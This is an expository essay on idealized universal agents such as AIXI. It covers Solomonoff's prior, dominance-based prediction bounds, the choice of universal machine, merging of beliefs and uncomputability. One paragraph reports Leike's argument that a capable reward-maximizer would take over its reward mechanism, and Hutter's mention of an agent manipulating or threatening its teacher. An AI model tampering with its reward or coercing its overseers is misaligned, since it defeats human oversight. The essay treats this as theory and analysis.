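# Which assumptions carry the weight in idealized universal agent models

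## What is a universal agent, and what does the model assume?

A universal agent is an idealized agent meant to learn and act well in every environment of a very large class, usually all the environments that a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. AIXI makes predictions using a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more credence. It chooses actions using sequential decision theory, the mathematics of picking actions whose consequences arrive later. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a limit case for studying what learning and planning could achieve with unlimited computation.

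Researchers disagree about how to use such a limit case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, places AIXI at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence and uses it as an upper bound on future systems. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) is more reserved. It treats AIXI as an abstract description of strong AI that omits the details of any learning algorithm, not as a plan for building one. On either view, a theorem about AIXI applies to another system only to the extent that its premises hold for that system.

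### The agent and its world

The model divides time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a number called the reward. In Leike's example the agent is a robot. Its actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

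A policy gives the probability of each next action for every possible history, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. An environment gives the probability of each next percept for every history and action, written $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$, and $\mu$ denotes the true environment. These definitions allow for a world with infinitely many states, where the latest observation may leave out most of what matters and a single mistake may be impossible to recover from. Most of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, excludes at least one of these possibilities.

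Adding up rewards over an endless future can give an infinite total, so the theory needs either a last step, $m$, or a discount, a sequence of weights $\gamma_t$ whose sum is finite. The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ below 1. The effective horizon is the number of future steps after which the remaining discounted reward falls below a chosen tolerance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of one per cent, it is 459 steps, however old the agent is. With weights $1/t^2$ and the same tolerance, an agent at step $t$ looks about $99t$ steps ahead, so its horizon grows with age.

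The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from now on:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all possible outcomes when policy $\pi$ interacts with environment $\nu$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

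### Weighing every possible world

An agent that knew $\mu$ would only have to plan. A universal agent does not know it, and starts from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$, the set of environments to which it gives some probability. Each hypothesis $\nu$ has a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and the agent's belief is the weighted average of them all, the mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

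The double bar separates the percepts from the actions, and only the percepts have probabilities here. The agent learns by Bayes' rule, so after each percept every hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how probable it had made that percept. The value of a policy under $\xi$ is then the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, using their current weights.

Solomonoff proposed a way to set the prior weights. His method fixes a universal machine $U$, in effect a programming language in which one can write any program, and gives each program $q$ of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program gets about one thousandth and a 20-bit program about one millionth. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. A related method counts only the shortest program for each environment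 $\nu$. The length of that program is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$, so the environment gets the weight $w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$. The two methods agree up to a constant factor.

The model doesn't need to treat random environments separately, because a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. The sum over programs equals a mixture over all lower semicomputable environments, which are those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but without a computable bound on the remaining error. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities can add up to less than one. Some authors interpret the missing probability, called the semimeasure loss, as the chance that interaction ends.

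The proofs rely mainly on a property called dominance. Suppose another machine $T$ assigns its own probabilities to data sequences. The universal machine $U$ can imitate $T$ by using an interpreter, a fixed piece of code $i$ bits long. $U$ therefore gives every sequence, whatever its length, at least $2^{-i}$ times the probability that $T$ gives it. With a 100-bit interpreter that fraction is extremely small, but it doesn't shrink as the data grow.

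### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is over every program $q$ that prints exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The agent learns only by eliminating programs that disagree with what has already happened. Each remaining program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and these contributions add up to the weight of one possible future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future from now until the end.

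The alternating operations on the left represent the planning. Each $\sum$ averages over the possible percepts, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They have to alternate in time order because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the percepts that precede it. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest average. A discounted version replaces the plain sum in the bracket with a discounted one. Fixing $U$, $m$ and finite sets of actions and percepts determines everything in AIXI except how to break ties.

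### A choice between two worlds

The following example, with just two hypotheses, is based on Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, which also appears in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015). In world A, going left brings a reward of 1 at every step forever, and going right brings 0 forever. In world B, the rewards are swapped. If the program for A has 3 bits and the program for B has 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. This four-to-one ratio gives the agent a belief of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B.

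The table gives the values for this choice, and for a less severe variant in which the agent may choose again at every step, with geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$. In the variant, the agent learns from the first reward which world is true, so a wrong first move loses one step's reward, a tenth of the total value.

| First action | Value in A (weight 0.8) | Value in B (weight 0.2) | Expected value |
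|---|---|---|---|
| Left, choice final | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Right, choice final | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Left, choice repeated | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Right, choice repeated | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |

The agent goes left in both versions. If B is the true world and the choice is final, the agent never earns anything again, even though it learns the truth after one step and predicts perfectly from then on. A different programming language could have given A the 5-bit program and B the 3-bit one, and the agent would then have gone right under the same equation. When the choice repeats, the language hardly matters, because the agent can switch after the first step.

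### The premises

The definitions contain six assumptions that later arguments lean on.

1. The environment is computable. Leike defends this on physical grounds: quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and a system of finite volume and energy holds finite information and passes through finitely many states per second. Genewein and colleagues call the assumption widely accepted, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve incomputable physics.

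2. The prior weights are universal. Every hypothesis in the class has positive weight, shorter programs usually have more, and dominance follows.

3. The utility is bounded and well-behaved. In AIXI it is a sum of rewards, which Leike confines to the range from 0 to 1. With unbounded rewards the expected total may be infinite, and "the best action" may no longer mean anything definite. Finite sets of actions and percepts belong here too, since they help to guarantee that a best policy exists.

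4. There is a horizon or a summable discount. As Genewein and colleagues note, no single way of trading present against future reward is the correct one, so somebody has to choose.

5. Computation is unlimited. The agent consults infinitely many programs, some of which run for ever. The planning alone is out of reach: with only two actions and two percepts, looking 20 steps ahead already means about a trillion branches.

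6. The agent stands outside its environment. It affects the world only through its actions, and the world affects it only through percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or a video game, but often false for agents in the real world, whose computers are part of that world.

The six assumptions are not independent. AIXI is uncomputable, so a world that contains an AIXI is also uncomputable and falls outside AIXI's hypothesis class. Putting the agent inside its world therefore also requires changing the class of worlds or the agent's computing power.

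### The conclusions

People draw five kinds of conclusions from the model. The first is that it learns fast. In any computable world, the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities, and their total error stays below a fixed bound.

The second is optimal action. Genewein and colleagues claim that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when one averages over all computable environments with the universal weights, which nearly restates the definition. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment, as the heaven-and-hell case shows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes AIXI's reputation as a gold standard to the generality of its hypothesis class, and adds that with a bad universal prior the agent may never come to act optimally.

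Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a universal measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the top score by construction.

The fourth conclusion is that Solomonoff's prior and AIXI are both uncomputable. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives this as the reason for the interest in practical approximations. In 2012, Hutter described AIXI as limit computable, meaning that a program could make guesses at AIXI's actions that eventually settle on the right ones. Leike later proved that exact AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable, though versions that come within any chosen margin of optimal value are.

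The last conclusion, that the agent would have a drive to take over the source of its reward, is the one that worries people. Leike argues that a capable reward-maximizer that can alter its own hardware and software will find that the most efficient way to get reward is to make the reward mechanism always give the maximum. Hutter was less sure. He imagined a robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combines its battery level and physical condition with marks from a teacher. He thought it would probably not hack its reward system, because doing so would make it die early and lose the long-run reward, though he listed manipulating or threatening the teacher among the possibilities. His answer assumes a long horizon and a robot that can die, and the second assumption is hard to reconcile with an agent that stands outside its world.

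### How to tell which premise matters

We can test whether a conclusion depends on a premise by removing that premise, keeping the others, and rechecking the proof. If the proof still works, the conclusion doesn't depend on the premise. A counterexample, which is a world, prior or utility that satisfies the remaining premises but makes the conclusion false, shows that it does. If the proof fails but we have no counterexample, the premise may still be unnecessary, because a different proof may exist.

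Weakening a premise is often more useful than deleting it. For instance, one can ask whether a result needs universal weights or only some positive weight on the true environment. The test can also reveal unlisted premises. In the heaven-and-hell case, all six premises hold, and the agent may still end up with no reward. In the gentler variant, the agent recovered because it could undo a mistake, but the definition of AIXI does not assume that mistakes can be undone.

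### Are the premises natural?

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, make the best case that the premises are more than a convenience for mathematicians. They say nothing about the agent's inner workings and require its behaviour to meet four conditions: computability, rationality, indifference and time consistency. Solomonoff's predictor follows from these, and a version for active agents leads to AIXI.

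The computability assumption comes from how the task is defined. Anyone who predicts how a sequence continues must supply a program that prints the prediction, so the alternatives under consideration are programs.

Rationality here means betting consistently. A bet assigns a payoff to each possible outcome, and the agent must be willing to accept or reject every bet. It accepts a bet exactly when it would reject the opposite side. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable bets are also acceptable. The agent accepts any bet that cannot lose and never rejects a sure gain. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such an agent behaves as if it had probabilities $p_i$ for the outcomes: it accepts the payoffs $x_i$ when $\sum p_ix_i$ is above zero and rejects them when it is below. In the geometric proof, the acceptable bets form a convex cone, the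 rejectable bets form its mirror image, and together they fill the space without overlapping in their interiors. A plane through the origin must therefore separate them, and its coefficients are the probabilities. An observer could measure these probabilities by offering the agent bets. In the two-world example, the observer could offer a bet that wins 1 in world A and loses some amount in world B. The agent accepts if the possible loss is below 4 and rejects if it is above 4, which reveals its weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

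The indifference assumption sets the agent's starting weights. Under it, the agent's preference between programs before any data arrive can depend only on their length and on the rewards at stake. The time consistency assumption determines how the agent updates those weights. It requires the agent to keep its choice when an observation agrees with what that choice predicted, so the relative weights of the surviving hypotheses must stay the same.

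Sunehag and Hutter also explain what goes wrong without each demand. Without the rationality axioms, an agent could pick the same short program every time. Without indifference, it could use any prior, and without time consistency, it could later change its mind about its initial beliefs. They include computability in the problem setup, so their derivation assumes the first premise and does not support it.

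Indifference is the weakest assumption. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of a box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. A code that first separates vegetables from fruit, and then apples from oranges, gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the two fruits 1/4 each. A code with one letter per object gives each of them 1/3. The agent is equally indifferent in both cases but ends up with different beliefs. A universal machine limits the difference to a constant factor, but somebody still has to choose the machine, and Sunehag and Hutter conceded in their 2015 paper that the prior can never be fully objective.

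To extend the betting argument to an infinite list of environments, Sunehag and Hutter assume that the stakes shrink towards zero further down the list, an assumption they call somewhat restrictive. Without it, the axioms allow, for example, an agent that judges a bet by its long-run average payoff along the list. This agent gives every individual environment zero probability, so its beliefs dominate none of them. An extra axiom excludes such agents by requiring the decision about an infinite list of payoffs to match the decision about every sufficiently long finite part of it. Rationality in the everyday sense therefore does not by itself produce the kind of prior that the theorems about AIXI need.

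The argument also covers only agents that are ready for every possible bet. Someone who wants a pizza on time can choose between two companies by judging which is more often punctual, without assigning probabilities. Probabilities become unavoidable when the agent must respond sensibly to every possible reward scheme. This requirement is reasonable for a universal agent but demanding for most others.

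On unlimited computation, Sunehag and Hutter wrote in 2015 that their strict axioms suit an agent that can optimize a plan for its entire life. For agents that cannot, they relaxed the rule about opposite sides of a bet. An agent that rejects one side must still accept the other, but it may now accept both, because in an unknown world it might learn only from the bets it takes. Unlike AIXI, the resulting agent has a set of priors instead of one, and acts on whichever gives the highest expected reward.

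## Does fast learning need a universal prior?

The claim that AIXI learns fast comes from the theory of sequence prediction, where the learner takes no actions and only assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The proof works for any belief that dominates the true process, including every mixture that has the true process among its hypotheses, so the prior doesn't have to be universal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that dominance can fail when an agent must predict its own actions as well as its percepts, but this problem doesn't affect a pure predictor.

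### The bound and its proof

Researchers usually score such predictions by log loss. If the predictor gave probability $p$ to the symbol that came next, the loss for that step is $-\ln p$. The loss is 0 when $p = 1$, about 0.69 when $p = 1/2$, and about 4.6 when $p = 1/100$. The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms.

Let $\mu$ be the true process and $\xi$ the predictor's belief. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the losses over $n$ steps add up to $-\ln\xi(x_{1:n})$. A predictor that knew $\mu$ would have a total loss of $-\ln\mu(x_{1:n})$, and the difference between the two totals is the excess loss. Now suppose that $\xi$ dominates $\mu$ with constant $w$, so that $\xi(x_{1:n})\ge w\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ for every sequence. Then

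$$\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\;\le\;\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{w\,\mu(x_{1:n})}\;=\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The inequality holds for every sequence that $\mu$ can produce, so it also holds on average. Its right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so the same bound applies to the total excess after any number of steps. The average excess per symbol therefore falls towards zero. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes the result this way.

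A bound on the total expected excess loss limits the errors in the predicted probabilities. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter shows that the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared differences between the predictions of $\xi$ and $\mu$ is at most the expected excess loss. In a binary sequence, each step at which $\xi$ is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to that sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most $50\ln(1/w)$. Hutter points out that only the last inequality uses dominance, so everything before it holds for any belief.

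The proof does not refer to programs or simplicity. A mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms $w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$, so it is at least as large as any single term. Every mixture therefore dominates each of its hypotheses, with that hypothesis's prior weight as the constant. The proof also holds for a list of 1,024 equally weighted predictors, provided one of them is true.

| Belief | Weight of the truth | Total excess log loss, at most | Wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence, at most | Expected steps off by more than 0.1, at most |
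|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 predictors, equal weights | $2^{-10}$ | 6.9 nats | 10 | 347 |
| Universal prior, truth has a 100-bit program | $2^{-100}$ | 69.3 nats | 100 | 3,466 |

Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol it considers most likely. If a guess is wrong, the true symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the sequence so far drops by at least half. This probability starts at 1 and never falls below $w$, so the predictor can make at most $\log_2(1/w)$ wrong guesses. Hutter shows that this limit is sharp for equal weights. For example, let the 1,024 hypotheses cover all possible ways to fill the first ten bits. Whatever a predictor guesses, one of the hypotheses makes all ten guesses wrong.

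Even a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes mistakes on a random sequence, and the number of extra mistakes made by a predictor that has to learn $\mu$ may grow with the square root of that number. Leike found that this growth happens only when the possible outcomes are nearly equally likely. If the true probabilities in a binary sequence always differ from 1/2 by at least $\varepsilon$, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon$. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, learning with the list of 1,024 predictors leads to fewer than 35 extra mistakes on average, however long the sequence.

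"Fast" here describes the total error, and the theorem doesn't specify when the errors occur. On a computable sequence, the universal predictor's confidence in the next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function, as Leike notes. Hutter (2007) gives an example in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. After $n$ ones in a row, the universal predictor gives a zero a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $n$. This probability jumps up whenever $n$ has a short description. If the ones represent daily sunrises, the predictor gives a higher probability to the sun not rising on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day of similar size. The total error stays finite despite these jumps because the probabilities have a finite sum.

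### What a universal prior adds

The lower figure in the table's first row is valid only if the truth is on the list. A universal prior covers every computable theory, including those no one has thought of, so nobody has to draw up the list in advance. Hutter illustrates the difference with Mercury's orbit, whose oddities astronomers knew long before Einstein's theory of gravity explained them. A Bayesian with a fixed list of theories would have had to add Einstein's theory afterwards and invent a prior weight for it. Under a universal prior, a theory patched to fit the data needs a longer program, so it starts with less weight.

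A universal predictor also does almost as well as any computable predictor, whether or not that predictor is right. If a 500-bit program can compute the mixture over the 1,024 predictors, the universal predictor's total loss exceeds the mixture's by at most about 347 nats on any sequence, even when the true process is incomputable. However, the universal predictor is uncomputable, since no computable predictor dominates all the others.

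Hutter argues that different weights on the same universal class essentially can't give better bounds. Any other prior with a short program improves the bound by at most a constant, and for most environments a number of errors proportional to their complexity is unavoidable.

The universal prior also allows a bound on the errors still to come. Suppose that every observation is the same picture and that the picture takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors is then about a million, which is too weak to be useful. But once the predictor has seen the picture, a short program that repeats it can predict the rest, and Hutter's bound on future errors drops to a small constant. In 2007 he knew of no comparable bound for priors in general.

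Other advantages that people credit to the universal prior also require only positive weight on the truth. Suppose a statistician models ravens as random draws with an unknown fraction of black ones, and spreads the prior evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1. After 100 black ravens, the probability that the next million are all black is about 0.01 per cent, and the probability that all ravens are black is still exactly zero. Hutter shows that the universal prior avoids this problem because it gives "all black" positive weight from the start. He also shows that the statistician can fix the problem by moving half of the prior onto that hypothesis, and the same 100 ravens then raise its probability to 99 per cent.

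Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, draws the same conclusion about Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Solomonoff's method favours short programs and predicts well, but Sterkenburg argues that this does not by itself justify the razor, because the proof of good prediction uses only dominance. One can define the universal predictor by feeding a machine random bits from coin flips and calculating the probability of each output. A program's weight depends on its length if the coin is fair and on which bits it contains if the coin is biased, yet both constructions yield the same family of universal predictors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that some predictors dominate every lower semicomputable hypothesis, and so have the same guarantees, without being equivalent to any universal mixture.

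Some preference among hypotheses is unavoidable. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so all but a few must be small. Under a universal prior, the choice of universal machine determines which hypotheses get the large weights.

### How much does the choice of machine matter?

The usual answer is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

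$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every } x .$$

The constant $c$ is the length of the longer of the two interpreters that let each machine simulate the other. Switching machines therefore changes the bound on excess loss by at most $c\ln 2$, however long the data is.

The choice of language still matters despite the theorem, because the constant can be as large as we like. For any file, we can design a universal language in which the program "0" prints that file and "1" followed by an ordinary program runs that program. Every ordinary program becomes only one bit longer, but a predictor that uses this language assigns a prior probability of at least 1/2 to the data reproducing the file.

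Sterkenburg explains that for two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol approach each other as the sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, we can choose machines that make the gap as large as we like. The theorem also doesn't imply that two universal predictors agree. On data from a computable process, both approach the true probabilities with probability 1 and so approach each other, but for every pair of universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

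Leike concludes that any finite-time guarantee must depend on the choice of machine. Hutter accepts that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary, and proposes lengthening the sequence by putting all our existing scientific knowledge before the data. This should help with machines that people consider reasonable, but the theory does not define "reasonable".

### Agreeing on what is impossible

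Dominance places a condition on every finite sequence, but learning is possible under a weaker condition, absolute continuity. The process $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\xi$ if every event with probability zero under $\xi$ also has probability zero under $\mu$. These events may concern the whole infinite future, such as "no white raven ever appears".

Leike gives an example in which absolute continuity holds and dominance fails. The true process produces a 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0, and is a fair coin after that. The predictor always assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome. On a run of $t$ ones, the ratio of the predictor's probability to the true one is $(3/4)^t$, which has no positive lower bound, so there is no dominance constant. But an endless run of ones has probability zero, and after the first 0 the predictor's probabilities are exactly right. The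 expected excess loss over all time is about 0.17 nats.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity is enough for the two sets of beliefs to merge. If $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\xi$, then with $\mu$-probability 1

$$\sup_A\big|\mu(A\mid x_{1:t})-\xi(A\mid x_{1:t})\big|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

The supremum covers every event $A$, so the predictor eventually has nearly correct beliefs about the entire future as well as the next symbol. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the theorem as a result about people, whose beliefs can merge even if they start from different priors.

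The theorem does not establish how fast learning happens. Leike fills part of this gap with a bound on mistakes. Where dominance provides a constant, this bound has a term that grows like $\ln\ln t$, which is only 2.6 after a million steps. The term has an unknown multiplier, so nobody can calculate its value in advance.

Absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging in this strong sense. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves this by contradiction. If absolute continuity fails, there is a sequence of events whose probability under $\xi$ shrinks to zero, while $\mu$ gives each of them probability above some fixed $\alpha > 0$. If the beliefs still merge, then after some number of steps $T$, $\xi$ and $\mu$ nearly agree about every event, given almost any history. There are only finitely many binary histories of length $T$, so $\xi$ gives events late enough in the sequence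 almost no probability after any of these histories. Then $\mu$ must also give those events almost no probability, which contradicts the lower bound $\alpha$.

A predictor can predict well without merging. Leike shows that the universal predictor never merges with a coin whose probability of heads is an incomputable number, yet it still predicts the coin well, because it gives weight to every rational bias and some of these are as close to the true one as we like. The fraction of steps at which its beliefs about the next few tosses are appreciably wrong tends to zero. No single prior, universal or not, merges with every possible bias.

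### A constant that shrinks

Dominance can also weaken gradually as the data grow. If the constant falls from $w$ to $w/n$ after $n$ steps, the same proof gives a bound of $\ln(1/w)+\ln n$. The extra term is 13.8 nats after a million steps, an average of about 0.000014 nats per step.

Statistical models usually have continuous parameters, so no single value has positive prior weight. Laplace's rule is the classic example. After $n$ tosses with $n_1$ heads, it gives the next head a probability of $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$, which corresponds to a uniform prior over the coin's bias. It gives any particular sequence with $n_1$ heads the probability $1/\big((n+1)\binom{n}{n_1}\big)$. A coin of any bias gives that sequence at most $1/\binom{n}{n_1}$, because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely and their total probability can't exceed 1. Laplace's rule therefore dominates every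 coin, including coins with incomputable biases, with the constant $1/(n+1)$. Over a million tosses, its total log loss is at most 13.8 nats more than that of the true coin, and it only needs to keep two counters.

For a smooth model with $d$ parameters, Hutter gives the expected excess log loss as about $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln n$ plus a constant. With ten parameters, this is about 69 nats after a million steps, the same as the universal prior's bound for a 100-bit program. If the true parameters are computable, the universal prior eventually does better because its total excess loss stays bounded, but this may take a very long time. For a coin whose bias has a 20-bit program, the universal bound is 13.9 nats. The excess loss of Laplace's rule, roughly $\tfrac12\ln n$, exceeds that only after about a trillion tosses.

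If the constant shrinks, the predictions may never settle. In an example adapted from Leike, the true sequence is all ones, and the predictor is certain of a 1 except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives a 1 probability 1/2. The predictor loses 0.69 nats at each of these steps, and its total loss through step $n$ never exceeds $\ln n$. Yet its predictions are off by 1/2 infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

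The average loss per step still approaches the best possible if the constant shrinks more slowly than exponentially. If it shrinks exponentially, the guarantee can become empty. For example, a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip learns nothing, but it dominates every process with a constant of $2^{-n}$ because it gives each binary sequence of length $n$ that probability.

### No true hypothesis in the class

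The proof of the bound never used the fact that $\mu$ generates the data. We can replace $\mu$ with any hypothesis $\nu$ in the class, and the same steps show that on every sequence

$$-\ln\xi(x_{1:n})\;\le\;-\ln\nu(x_{1:n})+\ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)} .$$

Sterkenburg uses this inequality to defend mixtures without assuming that nature is computable. For any data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of each hypothesis $\nu$ in the class by at most $\ln(1/w(\nu))$.

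The guarantee is relative to the hypotheses in the class, so it is of little use when they all predict badly. Suppose a coin is fair, but the class contains only two equally weighted hypotheses, which give heads probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The mixture's total loss is at most 0.69 nats more than that of either hypothesis. But each hypothesis loses on average about 0.14 nats more per toss than a predictor that knows the coin is fair, so after a million tosses the mixture is some 143,000 nats behind that predictor.

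The mixture's beliefs don't converge either. Every head triples the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin, and every tail divides them by three. A lead of five heads therefore makes the odds 243 to 1 in favour of that coin, and a lead of five tails makes them 243 to 1 against it. A fair coin produces leads of every size in both directions infinitely often, so the mixture keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and in the other.

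How well a mixture learns depends largely on how far the truth is from its class. Hutter shows that if a hypothesis with weight $w$ has a total expected excess loss of at most $c$ compared with the truth, the mixture's excess is at most $\ln(1/w)+c$. A slightly wrong hypothesis is therefore nearly as good as a true one if its total excess loss is finite. In the two-coin example, the errors continue at the same rate forever, so their total is infinite.

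The allowance $\ln(1/w(\nu))$ also varies between hypotheses, and in an infinite class it has no upper limit. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) proves that even with the best possible prior, a mixture can fall behind the best predictor for the class as a whole by more than any constant. Uncountable classes are worse, because no prior can give every member positive weight. In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) describes cases where the truth lies outside such a class and every mixture over it does badly, although some other predictor matches the best member. He recommends choosing a class large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if this increases the worst-case error.

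## Why is the universal prior uncomputable, and what changes when computing time counts?

If a hypothesis class includes every computable process, no program can compute a predictor that covers the whole class. Philosophers associate the proof with Hilary Putnam, who used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

### A sequence to defeat any predictor

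Take any computable predictor $\rho$ of binary sequences. At each step, run $\rho$ on the bits so far, find the bit to which it gives the lower probability, and write down that bit:

$$z_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\rho(1\mid z_{<t})>\tfrac12,\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$\rho$ gives each bit in this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. The recipe is a program, so the sequence is computable. Let $\mu$ be the process that produces it with certainty. If $\rho$ dominated $\mu$ with constant $w$, then $w\le\rho(z_{1:t})\le 2^{-t}$ would hold for every $t$, which is impossible for a positive $w$. Therefore, no computable predictor dominates every computable process. Solomonoff's prior does, so it can't be computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) reaches this conclusion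 by the same argument.

For example, Laplace's rule gives a 1 probability 1/2 before any data, so the recipe writes 1. The rule then gives a 1 probability 2/3, so the recipe writes 0, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The result is 101010..., on which Laplace's rule never does better than a coin flip. A cleverer predictor would detect the alternation, but the recipe would produce a different sequence for that predictor. The defeating sequence is also hardly more complicated than the predictor, because a program only slightly longer than the one that computes $\rho$ can produce the sequence that defeats it.

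### Why some of the probability goes missing

No program can list exactly the computable measures (processes whose probabilities add up to exactly 1). If one could, it could also mix them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and compute the mixture to any accuracy, because the far end of the list has almost no weight. The mixture would then be a computable measure that dominates all the others, which the diagonal argument rules out. The obstacle to making the list is that no general test can tell whether a program will go on assigning probabilities forever or get stuck.

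The theory avoids this problem by including the programs that get stuck. A program can list the members of this larger class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and the mixture of all of them is itself a member. The diagonal recipe no longer yields a computable sequence, because it would have to determine whether the probability of a 1 is above 1/2. That probability is a ratio of two numbers that a program can only approximate from below. Either number may still rise, so the ratio may move in either direction. A sequence that defeats the universal prior exists, but it lies outside the class the prior covers.

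This solution works only if some probability is missing. Suppose the probabilities of 0 and 1 had to add up to 1, and a program had computed lower bounds of 0.59 and 0.40 for them. The probability of 0 would then lie between 0.59 and 0.60, and further computation could narrow that range as much as we like. A lower semicomputable measure is therefore always computable, so a lower semicomputable predictor can be universal only if some of its probability is missing. Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 doesn't make them less accurate, but the rescaled prior is only limit computable.

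The assumption that the world is computable is separate from the assumption that the prior is computable. Laplace's rule is a computable prior that predicts coins well even when their bias is an incomputable number. The list of 1,024 predictors can be a computable prior for a computable world. The diagonal argument only excludes a single computable prior for every computable world. The physical case for a computable world therefore also implies that nobody can build a universal predictor, because if physics is computable, so is every device in the universe. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that may answer certain questions about themselves at random, offer one way around such arguments.

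### Levels of uncomputability

Leike and Hutter measured how far AIXI is from being computable using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts yes-or-no questions by how many alternating uses of "there is" and "for all" they need. "Is there a step at which this program halts?" needs only one "there is", so it belongs to the class $\Sigma_1$. A computer can confirm a yes by running the program, but if the answer is no, the computer may wait forever. The opposite questions, such as "Does this program run forever?", form the class $\Pi_1$. Questions in both classes form $\Delta_1$, and a computer can always answer them.

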